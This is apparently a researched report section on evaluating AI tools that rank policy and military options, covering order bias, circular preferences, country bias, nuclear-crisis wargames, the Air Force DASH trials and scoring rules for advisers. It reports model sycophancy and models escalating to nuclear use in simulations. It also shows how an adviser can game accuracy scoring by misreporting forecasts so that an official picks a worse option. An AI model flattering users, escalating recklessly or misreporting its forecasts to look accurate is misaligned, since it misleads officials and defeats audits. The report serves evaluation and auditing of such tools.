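Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options before every run. In the crisis scenarios, each position got between 16.5% and 22.7% of the answers, so position had only a small effect. The worst case was Llama on arms control, where the only choice was whether to cooperate. Llama picked the option listed second 65% of the time, as it would if position alone decided about three in ten answers and had no influence on the rest.

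The team concludes that position is not a major practical concern. That is reasonable for its own averages, because shuffling makes the effects cancel out. But an official who asks once sees only one order, so the effects don't cancel out. Shuffling also means that the agreement figures in the table reflect both random draws and changes of order, which the study doesn't separate.

Position matters in pairwise comparison too. The evidence comes from a different task, in which a language model judges which of two chatbot answers is better. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that, for stronger judges, showing every pair in both orders reduced inconsistency more than picking an order at random. Using both orders doubles the number of questions, from 45 to 90 for ten options.

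### Judgements that go round in a circle

The same paper is about circular, or non-transitive, preferences, as in the flood example (evacuation over sandbags, sandbags over the gate, the gate over evacuation). *ELSPR* (2025), also on language models as judges, notes that researchers have found such cycles even in advanced models such as GPT-4, and that trying six prompt templates did little to remove them. Neither paper tested policy options. These might produce more cycles than chatbot answers do, because a model may compare evacuation with sandbags by lives saved but sandbags with the gate by cost.

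A ranking method has to turn the circle into an ordered list. Some programs save time by comparing every option with one fixed baseline, but then the choice of baseline determines which option comes first. With sandbags as the baseline, evacuation wins its comparison and the gate loses, so the order is evacuation, sandbags, gate. With the gate as the baseline, sandbags come first and evacuation last. With evacuation as the baseline, the gate comes first. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that rankings also depended on the baseline when language models ranked other models this way.

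Its proposed remedy is to compare every pair and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This is a statistical method that gives each option $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}.$$

The software looks for the strengths that best fit all the comparisons. Suppose the model compares each pair of flood options ten times. Evacuation beats sandbags nine times, sandbags beat the gate six times, and the gate beats evacuation six times. The majorities still form a circle. But when every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry order follows the number of wins, and evacuation has 13, the gate 10 and sandbags 7. The governor therefore sees the gate ranked above sandbags, although the model chose sandbags over the gate in six of their ten comparisons.

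In the tests on chatbot answers, this method agreed better with human judgements than the fixed baseline did. However, it produces a consistent ranking even when the model's judgements are inconsistent. An auditor can detect this inconsistency by comparing the fitted win probabilities with the actual results. Here the fitted strengths imply that the gate should beat sandbags about 60% of the time, but it won 40%.

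Some circles are only noise. A model that has no preference among three options and answers each pair at random will produce a circle a quarter of the time. A circle that appears only once may mean that the options are close. If it persists over many repetitions with each pair presented in both orders, the model's comparisons don't fit any single ranking, and the display should probably show this.

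### Wording, and what the user seems to want

In an earlier study of military crisis simulations, described by Jensen and colleagues, Shrivastava and colleagues found that models' decisions changed when a prompt was reworded or run again. The nuclear benchmark tests stronger changes to the prompt. One version of each crisis prompt includes a sentence describing the situation as a threat to the state's survival and another mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Together, these sentences raised the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly.

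It isn't clear how much of this is a fault. A threat to a state's survival is relevant information, and a good adviser might well respond to it. But the sentence mentioning a nuclear strike adds only emphasis, because the list of options already includes one. The study always added the two sentences together, so their effects can't be separated. A cleaner audit test would change the emphasis while keeping the facts the same.

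The language of the prompt can also affect a model's recommendations. Jensen and colleagues summarise research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese than in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether cultural associations in a language's training data can strengthen restraint. A ministry shouldn't assume that results from tests in another language apply to the language it works in.

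Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with whatever view the user reveals. One likely cause is that developers train models towards answers that people rate highly, which rewards agreement if raters prefer answers that match their own opinions. In the AlgorithmWatch case where changing the addressee reversed the answer, the prompt only implied a political view. An official who writes "I'm inclined to open the gate, but please rank the options" reveals their view much more clearly.

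A simple test for sycophancy is to send the model the same options three times, first without an opinion, then with a sentence in which the minister favours one option, and then with a sentence in which she favours another. The nuclear benchmark comes close to this but can't be used to measure sycophancy, because every arms control and proliferation prompt includes a local official's opinion and there is no version without it for comparison. Neutral prompts would not reveal sycophancy either, however many were used, because it appears only when the user expresses a view.

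### Which country, and whose politics

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), an earlier CSIS study, tested whether advice depends on who receives it. It used 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a state declares a border treaty void and must either accept the old border or send troops to occupy the disputed area. The researchers put different countries into the same text, such as China and Russia or the United States and Mexico, which produced 66,473 questions.

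When the only options were force and no force, three of the seven models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama 3.1) recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. The results were similar on just the scenarios that all five countries shared. Qwen2 and the small Llama recommended escalation most often, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the models that recommended it least. In scenarios with three options, the small Llama chose force at a rate 26% higher than a larger model from the same family. A department that switches to a smaller version of its model to save money may therefore get different advice.

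These models date from 2024, and a conference version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), adds only one, from DeepSeek. The nuclear benchmark tested newer models and found a different pattern. On average, models recommended nuclear options most often to North Korea (31% of answers), followed by Pakistan (20%), and least often to the United States (10%). The two results can both be right, because a state with strong conventional forces needs nuclear threats less, so a model might recommend conventional force to it more often and nuclear force less often.

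It is harder to tell whether such differences are biases. Pakistan's real policy includes threatening early nuclear use against a conventional attack, while China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. In a smaller check where models could reject the listed options, 25% of the answers given to China mentioned that pledge, and advice that ignored it would be poor. Jensen and colleagues say that calling a difference a bias would require a neutral reference point, which their study lacks. Their scenarios also leave out present-day alliances, so the country's name is the model's only source of context. An auditor can at least check whether the model's stated reasons for treating two countries differently are true.

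A developer's nationality predicts little about how forceful a model's recommendations will be. In the crisis scenarios, the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek recommended nuclear options most often, and ERNIE, also Chinese, recommended them least. A model that is restrained on one subject is not necessarily restrained on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends that governments routinely test and audit models for such tendencies. The results suggest that the tests should cover the subject on which the department wants advice.

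Domestic politics can also bias a model's judgements, and at least one government that tests its models carefully has not yet measured this. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) evaluated more than 30 language models for the City of Amsterdam. An advisory board of city staff named political bias as a concern, but the first version of the evaluation left it out as less urgent. It did measure social bias, meaning different treatment by age, origin, disability or gender, and found that this had little to do with a model's quality or price. The tests covered general government work in Dutch and no rankings of options, but they suggest that a more expensive model won't necessarily be more impartial.

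### How sure the model sounds

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the forecasts it makes with 80% confidence should come true. Testing calibration requires outcomes to compare with, and a recommendation such as "evacuate tonight" has no simple outcome to check. A tester can check the factual claims and forecasts behind the recommendation, such as the height of the river at noon.

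The Amsterdam team scored models separately on factuality (how often they answer correctly) and honesty (whether they indicate when they lack the knowledge to answer). Models that scored high on factuality did not necessarily score high on honesty. The city's advisers had said they would accept a model that fails to answer, as long as it discloses its limits. A department that chooses a model for accuracy alone may get one that is usually right but does not indicate when it is guessing.

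Even a good caveat may have no effect on the model's choice. In one of the simulated crises described below, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and escalated dramatically in the same turn. This warning shows only that the model can generate one, though an official might reasonably take it as a sign of caution. A tester should therefore also check whether the recommendation becomes more cautious when the warning appears.

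### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own.

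The models chose actions from an ordered list of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave them only verbal descriptions of the options, but assigned each option a number from −95 to 1,000 and measured escalation by the thresholds a model crossed. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each threshold. The percentages are consistent with a total of 14 per model, counting both sides of the game each model played against itself.

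| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 and above) | Tactical nuclear use (450 and above) | Threat of strategic strikes (850 and above) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No side chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most accommodating move that any side chose was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of all actions.

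Deadlines had the largest effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, its median highest rung was 175, and it lost all four games against rivals. In games that ended at a fixed turn, the median was 900, and it won six of eight. In one of these, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and had taken GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude's usual ceiling was 850 with or without a deadline. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time frame, because a model that looks safely restrained under one can become aggressive under another.

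The conclusion is sensible advice for testers, but the games are weak evidence about what a deadline does by itself. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios and says he can't fully isolate them from the rest of the story. In his breakdown of GPT-5.2's games, no scenario appears both with and without a deadline. The games without a deadline came from two scenarios, a shift of power between states and a test of an alliance. The games with one came from four others, including a regime fighting for survival and the fear of a first strike. Payne also notes that the samples are small. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical use in 17% of cases without a deadline, which is one case in six.

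The rules also favoured escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession would usually have lost territory, which may partly explain why no model made one. GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident rule that sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war.

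Payne responds to the objection that basing the leaders and arsenals on the early Cold War may have primed the models to act out a Cold War script. He replies that some historical grounding is useful, that each model played both sides, and that the three models behaved very differently under the same framing. Those differences show that the framing didn't determine everything, but because every game used it, the study can't show how much escalation there would have been without it. Every game was also in English, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* points out.

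The main limit of this evidence for option rankings is that the models were playing heads of government who wanted to win. None of them listed options for an official, gave the arguments against its first choice or answered to anyone. GPT-5.2 was also tested in the nuclear benchmark, where it advised a state by answering one multiple-choice question at a time. Every model in that benchmark recommended actual nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on crises, whereas GPT-5.2 reached nuclear use in 64% of its games. Part of the contrast arises because one study counted games and the other counted single answers. But a player with a 2% chance of nuclear use on every turn would reach it in only about 27% of games of average length. The role, the opponent and the scoring seem to account for much of the rest.

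How aggressive a model appears depends partly on the answers a benchmark allows. Jensen and colleagues repeated some prompts with "none of the above" as an extra option, and models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. They did so in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, each time proposing cooperation with conditions, which the original yes-or-no choice had ruled out. Most of the 40 alternatives resembled a listed option with something added. In the earlier benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards force when the only alternative was no force, but mostly recommended a threat once the list included one, which is a reasonable response to a better list.

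Comparisons with human experts are scarcer. The main one is Lamparth and colleagues' 2024 study of a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne says it found models significantly more aggressive than the human participants. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* quotes the study's own, more careful wording, that the responses "can be more aggressive" and that changes to the scenario affect them significantly. Rivera and colleagues, also in 2024, found that most models escalated in games between invented nations, often suddenly. Other work, cited in the 2025 CSIS benchmark, found that using AI in a war game doesn't necessarily lead to escalation. The 2026 benchmark has no human answers, and its team lists collecting them as future work. Without them, an official can't tell from a nuclear-option rate of 8% or 23% whether a model is more or less aggressive than her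 current advisers.

### What averaging removes

The usual remedy for unsteady answers is to ask many times and combine the results. To see what this can fix, split the score that a model gives an option in one run into three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{merit} + b + e.$$

Here $b$ is an error that every run shares and $e$ is a random error that changes from run to run. If the random errors are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, averaging over $n$ runs reduces the variance of the random error to $\sigma^2/n$ but leaves $b$ unchanged.

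Random variation between runs is part of $e$. If a model picks evacuation over sandbags in 60% of runs, the majority of five runs will favour evacuation about 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 runs about 85% of the time. Five runs, the number used in the CSIS benchmark, are therefore too few to settle a close call. Circular preferences that arise from noise also tend to disappear with more runs. For DeepSeek, 78% of the nuclear recommendations came from prompts on which other runs gave a non-nuclear answer. Taking the majority answer would remove these recommendations when they were in the minority, but when three of five runs favoured a nuclear option, it would make the advice look firmer than it was.

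If every run lists the options in the same order, order effects are part of $b$ and averaging doesn't reduce them. They cancel only if the tool varies the order. Two options have only two possible orders. Ten options have more than 3.6 million, but ten orders are enough to put every option in every position once if the tool moves the top option to the bottom each time. These rotations don't remove effects that depend on which options are next to each other, so it is useful to add random shuffles.

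Most of the other faults are the same in every run, so averaging over runs doesn't remove them. If the prompt reveals the minister's opinion, it does so in all 100 runs. The same is true of a loaded phrase, the language of the prompt and the name of the country. Averaging over several wordings helps with accidental differences between them, provided that the wordings aren't all biased in the same direction. A circular preference (A over B, B over C, C over A) also remains if it appears whichever option is listed first, because it is part of how the model compares the options.

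Using several models can reduce errors peculiar to one of them, but it can't remove errors they share, and models trained on much of the same text are likely to share some. Seven of the eight models in the nuclear benchmark recommended nuclear options most often to North Korea. If that is a bias, a vote among them would reproduce it.

A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the crisis scenarios and recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers. Running the scenarios more times would measure how often it does so more precisely, but would not show whether any of those recommendations was justified.

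## How can a ranking be tested when only one option is carried out?

An auditor judging whether a recommendation was justified would like to compare what happened with what would have happened under every other option on the list, but can observe only what happened. If the governor evacuates the town and the river then breaks through the levee, nobody learns whether sandbags would have held the river back or opening the gate would have lowered the water enough.

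Let $Y_i$ be the value of the outcome if option $i$ is carried out. A ranking is a claim about averages, namely that $E[Y_1] \ge E[Y_2] \ge E[Y_3]$ and so on. Only one option is carried out, so we observe a single draw of one $Y_i$. The governor's four options can be ordered in 24 ways, and a single outcome rules out none of them. For example, an evacuation that saved every life may still have been worse than opening the gate, which might also have saved every life and let people stay in their homes.

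Comparing outcomes across many similar decisions only partly solves the problem. Suppose a hundred towns face floods and half of them evacuate. Officials tend to evacuate where the danger is greatest, so the evacuated towns may have more deaths on average even if evacuating always saves lives. Auditors therefore rely on substitutes for the missing outcomes, each of which addresses a somewhat different question from the one the governor asked.

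### Agreement with experts and with past decisions

An auditor can ask experts to rank the same options and compare their rankings with the tool's, as the Pennsylvania team compared GPT-4 with its own lab. This catches gross errors. If every hydrologist ranks waiting last and the tool ranks it first, somebody should find out why. But the experts haven't seen the outcomes of the untried options either, so they and the tool may share a mistake, and a tool that is better than the experts will be marked wrong wherever it disagrees with them. The auditor also needs to measure how closely the experts agree with one another. If two hydrologists' rankings correlate at only 0.5, a correlation of 0.5 between the tool and either of them is not evidence that the tool is bad.

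*Street-Level AI* (2025) compared language models' rankings of people for homelessness services with two standards, the official points systems and the record of what caseworkers had actually allocated. The models ranked people rather than policy options, but an auditor of option rankings would probably use the same standards. The models' rankings had almost no correlation with the points systems, and sometimes a negative one, and they predicted the actual allocations poorly. These results are a good reason not to replace caseworkers with an off-the-shelf model, but they don't show whether the people the models ranked first would have gained more from the help, because neither standard measures that.

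Scoring a tool on how well it matches past decisions also rewards it for repeating past mistakes. A better back-test (a test on historical cases) uses decisions whose results are known and checks whether the tool ranks the options that turned out badly near the bottom. The set has to include successes as well as failures, since otherwise a tool that always ranked the actual choice last would get a perfect score. Because only the chosen option's result is known, the test can't check the order of the others.

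### Cases the model may have read about

Back-testing has a second problem with language models, because their training text may include accounts of the outcome. Suppose a tester describes the situation in October 1962, when American aircraft had photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, and asks a model to rank an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade. The model ranks the blockade first. President Kennedy chose a blockade, and the model's training text almost certainly included some of the many books and articles that describe how the crisis ended. Its answer therefore reveals little about how it would rank options in a crisis that nobody has written about yet.

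Researchers call this contamination. Even a moderate amount can make a useless tool look good. If a model remembers the ending in a share $m$ of the test cases and answers those correctly, and is right with probability $p$ on the rest, its score will be

$$m + (1-m)p.$$

A model that has memorized 40% of the cases and guesses at random between two options on the rest will score about 70%, but it will be right only half the time in a new crisis.

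Changing the names in a historical case may not help much, because a model can still recognise the Cuban Missile Crisis from a superpower, an island and some missiles. A tester can ask the model which real event a case resembles and drop the cases it identifies, but a model that fails to name an event may still have learned what historians concluded about it. Safer test cases are those that ended after the model's training cutoff or come from files that were never public. Recent cases are few, and the next version of the model will probably have been trained on accounts of them, so they have to be replaced. The tester also has to turn off web search if the tool has it.

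A case file on a past crisis can also hint at the outcome, because whoever writes it knows which of the many warnings turned out to matter and is likely to include that one. Using only documents dated before the decision reduces this risk, but the person choosing them may still be influenced by knowing the outcome.

### Simulated outcomes

A simulation predicts an outcome for every option, including those nobody will carry out. This can be a strong test for the governor's flood, because a hydrologist can check the model against earlier floods, some with the gate open and some with it closed, before relying on it to predict this one.

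Simulating people is harder. The 2024 survey *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* describes work by Xiao and colleagues in which language models played the residents, head and adviser of an island town during a water pollution crisis. A tester could simulate such a crisis many times under each policy and rank the policies by the results. The survey also describes WarAgent, which uses language models to simulate historical conflicts. Contamination is a problem here too, since a simulated war may follow the real one only because the model was trained on accounts of it.

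If the same language model ranks the policies and plays the residents, agreement between the ranking and the simulation shows mainly that the model is consistent. Suppose it wrongly assumes that people obey evacuation orders. It will rank evacuation first, and its simulated residents will leave when told to. Using a different model for the residents helps only if that model doesn't make the same assumption.

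*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a design study in emergency preparedness, reports that scholars disagree about whether simulations with language-model agents are useful for policy, and argues that evaluating the systems in isolation can't settle the question. The policymakers in the study were dissatisfied with tabletop exercises and older simulations, which work poorly when everyone's actions affect everyone else's. Language-model simulations could become useful to them if designed in particular ways, and more so in some policy fields than in others.

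A simulation can be useful to planners without being accurate enough to rank their options. For example, it can show that two evacuation routes meet at the same narrow bridge, even if it can't predict how many people would drive there. To rank evacuation above sandbags, it has to estimate the size of the effects roughly correctly for both.

### What the Air Force measured in Las Vegas

Experts can also judge separately whether each option would work, including options that nobody carries out. They don't have to agree on how to rank them. The US Air Force judged AI-generated plans this way in 2025, in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming).

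For DASH-2, in July, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers had two weeks to build tools for choosing the best available weapon system against an identified target. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, when a tasking order appeared, the software produced a ranked list of suitable weapons, often with reasons, and a battle manager chose from it. The developers often sat beside the battle managers and revised their code in response to comments. Although the tools ranked options, the published results unfortunately don't concern the rankings.

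DASH-3, in September, covered a wider range of problems. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* lists examples such as planning an airstrike, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The tools had to produce whole courses of action.

| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the tools | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
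| Speed of the humans | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Viable and valid plans, tools | About 70% for one company's tool | 97% for the best tool |
| Viable and valid plans, humans | No percentage published; error rate described as similar to the tools' | 48% |

*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's own account of DASH-2, describes the software's accuracy as on par with that of humans. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the experiments, was more guarded, telling journalists that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, Breaking Defense, 2025). Both statements can be true, because the human crews also made mistakes.

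In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a plan that proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud and bad weather. Such a plan doesn't look absurd, so to catch the error a battle manager has to know how the sensor works and think to check the weather. As Breaking Defense points out, subtle errors take more expertise to catch than blatant ones.

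The number of plans makes this worse. Two of the tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70% of them were viable, about 90 of the 300 would be faulty. One faulty plan at the top of a list, in front of somebody with seconds to choose, could do much more harm than 90 at the bottom. The viability figure doesn't capture this difference, because it would still be 70% if every list were reversed.

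According to Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, a single fix to one company's algorithm would have raised its figure from about 70% to more than 90%. He may well be right, but this is a prediction. Programmers can usually fix errors they have already seen, so a fair test would need new problems.

In the headline result from DASH-3, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the humans' plans. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's account, presents these results as initial. Ohlund himself gave most of the caveats when he spoke to Breaking Defense.

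The 97% is the score of the best of the six companies' tools (the Air Force's programmers entered a seventh), while the 48% describes the humans as a whole. The highest of several scores tends to overstate how good that tool is. Suppose six tools all had a true rate of 80% and judges assessed 20 plans from each. The highest score would average about 91% through luck alone. The published accounts don't give the number of plans or the other tools' scores, so outsiders can't work out how large this effect was, but it is very unlikely to explain the whole 49-point gap. A fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best human crew, or the average tool against the average crew.

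Both sides received a briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The winning company had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated all the narrative text so that its software could process them. Such preparation is a legitimate part of building a tool, but a commander in a crisis will receive some documents that nobody has had time to prepare.

The humans were working outside their training. Most knew the Air Force's air operations, but the organisers gave them problems involving ships, space and electronic warfare, with an hour to solve them under constant pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also lacked the classified networks and data they normally use. Ohlund said he wanted a realistic environment, including the stress, and real crises do tend to be unfamiliar and stressful. Breaking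 Defense notes that the scenario was also unfamiliar to the software. Unlike the best tools, the people often forgot or misremembered details from the briefing. The result is decent evidence that a well-prepared tool can turn a defined set of facts into workable plans faster than tired people can, but weak evidence about how the tool compares with an experienced joint staff using its own systems.

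The 97% result in DASH-3 also provides little evidence about the infrared problem from DASH-2. Henley explains that the DASH-3 simulation didn't fully include weather and that staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. A tool could therefore reach 97% in the simulation and still send a heat-seeking weapon into cloud.

A commander needs only one good plan, and the two sides differed less in how often they supplied at least one than the percentages suggest. If a human crew offers three plans, as in DASH-2, and each has an independent 48% chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is $1 - 0.52^3$, or about 86%. The independence assumption makes this figure generous, since one misunderstanding can spoil all three plans. But someone still has to pick a viable plan, and the experiment's published figures don't show how well the crews or the tools did that.

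Most importantly, viability only shows whether a plan is workable. Two plans can both be viable even if one risks twice as many aircraft. To test the ranking, the Air Force could have asked experts to compare pairs of plans without knowing how the tool ranked them, then counted how often they preferred the higher-ranked plan. It had all the materials for this test in DASH-2, where the tools' output was already ranked.

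Ohlund considered none of the six companies' tools from DASH-3 ready for operational use. Later experiments have combined several tools. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes a May 2026 experiment in which one tool identified possible threats, a second matched them with weapons and other capabilities, and a third generated courses of action. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way but early trends again showed faster decisions. Maintaining quality is harder with several tools. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time. Another DASH event followed in July 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions data on the operators' workload but gives no new viability figures.

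### Forecasts that come true or don't

Most rankings depend on forecasts, some of which can be checked against what happens. For example, a tool may rank evacuation first because it forecasts a 70% chance that the river will rise above four metres. An auditor can collect hundreds of such forecasts, recorded before the events, and check their calibration and accuracy. The outcomes can't have contaminated the tool's training data, because they hadn't happened when it made the forecasts.

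A good forecasting record is evidence about one part of the ranking. It doesn't show that the tool weighs lives against cost sensibly or that it included the right options. The record also covers mainly questions that resolve quickly and clearly. A tool that is excellent at predicting next week's river levels may be poor at predicting whether a neighbouring state will take offence at a troop movement.

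The most useful forecasts for an auditor are about events that the decision can't affect. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a theoretical paper on rewarding honest advice, shows that if the value of every option depends on some outside event, an auditor who knows the outcome of that event can calculate what each option would have been worth, whether or not anyone followed the advice. In the flood example, the outside event might be the amount of water arriving from the hills, which is the same whatever the governor does. The following scores for total harm are invented.

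| Option | Harm if little water arrives | Harm if much water arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 20 | 20 |
| Open the gate | 15 | 25 |
| Sandbags | 5 | 60 |
| Wait | 2 | 90 |

Once the water has come, the auditor can fill in the missing outcomes from one column. The two columns give opposite orders, so judging a tool on a single flood would be unfair. At a 30% chance of much water, opening the gate has the lowest expected harm (18, against 20 for evacuating), so it was good advice even if the water then came. Over many floods, the auditor can compare the average harm from the tool's first choices with the average harm from what officials did.

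This method is about as close as anyone can get to grading a whole ranking. It is only as reliable as the table, which comes from an engineer's model and weights that someone chose. It fails altogether when the decision changes the event. An enemy's reaction to an airstrike, for example, depends on whether there was an airstrike, so no single column of the table applies to every option.

### When accuracy rewards bad advice

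If the event does depend on the decision, scoring an adviser on accuracy can make the advice worse. The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the squared error, $(r-y)^2$, where $r$ is the reported probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an adviser who believes the true probability is $p$, the expected loss is

$$E[(r-y)^2] = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2.$$

The first part doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when $r = p$, so a forecaster can expect the best score only by reporting honestly. A score with this property is called strictly proper. Such scores work very well for ordinary forecasts, such as whether it will rain tomorrow.

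Suppose an official must choose between option A, which succeeds with probability 0.6, and option B, which succeeds with probability 0.1. She picks the option with the higher reported probability and scores the adviser on that option alone, since she never sees the other outcome. If the adviser honestly reports 0.6 and 0.1, she picks A, and the adviser's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If the adviser instead reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, she picks B, and the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09.

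Nobody tries A, so the adviser's false forecast for it is never tested. The official's chance of success has dropped from 60% to 10%, but an auditor checking the record would find low errors and perfect calibration, because the options tried after a 10% forecast succeeded 10% of the time.

The fault comes from the first part of the formula, $p(1-p)$, which is smallest when the outcome is nearly certain. The adviser therefore gains equally by steering the official towards options that will predictably fail or predictably succeed.

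*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a case with a different motive. A company is choosing between solar and wind power, and it pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports this, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she reports solar honestly but falsely claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company invests in solar, which she believes is the worse option. Her correction to the solar forecast then counts, and she can expect a positive score of 2/9.

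### Repairs, and what they cost

One repair is to choose at random now and then. The official takes the option with the better forecast most of the time but gives every other option some chance, and she divides the adviser's loss by the probability with which she selected the option. If she selects option $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and its expected loss is $\ell_i$, the adviser's total expected loss is

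$$\sum_i \pi_i \cdot \frac{\ell_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_i \ell_i,$$

the same as if she had carried out every option and scored them all. Suppose that she takes the better-looking option 90% of the time. An honest adviser now expects 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. The adviser who claims 0.05 for A expects 0.5425 on A and 0.09 on B, which makes 0.6325, so the lie no longer pays.

The division is essential because without it, under the same random choice, the honest adviser expects a loss of 0.225 and the dishonest one expects a lower loss of about 0.135. Chen and colleagues compare the official to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions he rarely marks unless those questions count for correspondingly more when he does mark them.

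Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule makes honesty strictly best for a single adviser if the official always picks an option by a fixed rule. Chen and colleagues extended this to markets with many advisers, and showed that every option must have some chance of selection. If two advisers disagree only about an option that will never be tried, any given report has the same expected score for both. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both. There are exceptions for a single adviser, but they are rare. Chen and colleagues also proved the converse, that any way of choosing that gives every option a chance can be paired with a score that rewards honesty.

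In principle, the official could give the other option only a tiny chance of being chosen. If she took her favourite 99% of the time, the probability of success in the example would fall only from 60% to 59.5%. But she would then test the other option about once in a hundred decisions and multiply the loss by 100 when she did, so an adviser's pay would depend mostly on a few rare draws.

Governments can rarely choose policies by random draw. After a deadly flood, a governor could not justify having followed a draw that favored waiting when she thought evacuation was best. Major decisions are also too few for the averages to be reliable, and the official has to keep her promise to follow the draw even when she knows the result is a mistake. Random choice is easier to defend for small, frequent and reversible decisions, such as which of two reminder letters to send to taxpayers. Restricting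 the draw to options with nearly equal forecasts would limit the loss from picking the worse one, but an adviser who knew about the restriction could understate A a little more to keep it out of the draw.

The official can also ask for only a recommendation. Chen and colleagues show that she can then reward the adviser according to how well things turn out, and doesn't need to choose at random. An adviser who earns a fee when the plan succeeds will recommend A, because a 0.6 chance of earning the fee is better than a 0.1 chance. But the fee gives the adviser no reason to order the other options carefully, so it is less suitable when the official wants a ranking.

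Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* analyses this setting, where the official always follows the recommendation and then pays the adviser according to the forecast and the result. The paper proves that she can strictly reward honesty about the recommended option and its expected value, but not about other features of its outcome, such as how widely the results might vary. Any reward for predicting those features accurately would tempt the adviser towards options that are easy to predict. For example, if the best option has four equally likely outcomes and a bad option has only one possible outcome, a quadratic accuracy score gives an honest forecaster 0.25 for the best option and 1 for the bad one.

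The rewards that work all amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the result. Suppose each share pays $1 if the recommended option succeeds, and the first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents and so on. If option A has a 60% chance of success, each share in it is worth 60 cents on average, so an adviser who recommends A will buy about 60 shares and can expect a profit of about $17.70. If B has a 10% chance, an adviser who recommends it will buy about 10 shares and can expect only 45 cents. The adviser therefore recommends the better option, and the number of shares bought shows its chance of success.

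For a government, the result is hard to define. Giving an adviser a financial share in "the outcome of the flood" requires a single number that combines deaths, costs and ruined farmland, and whoever sets that number is choosing weights again. If it leaves out farmland, the adviser has a financial reason to ignore farmland. Some policies also take ten years to show results.

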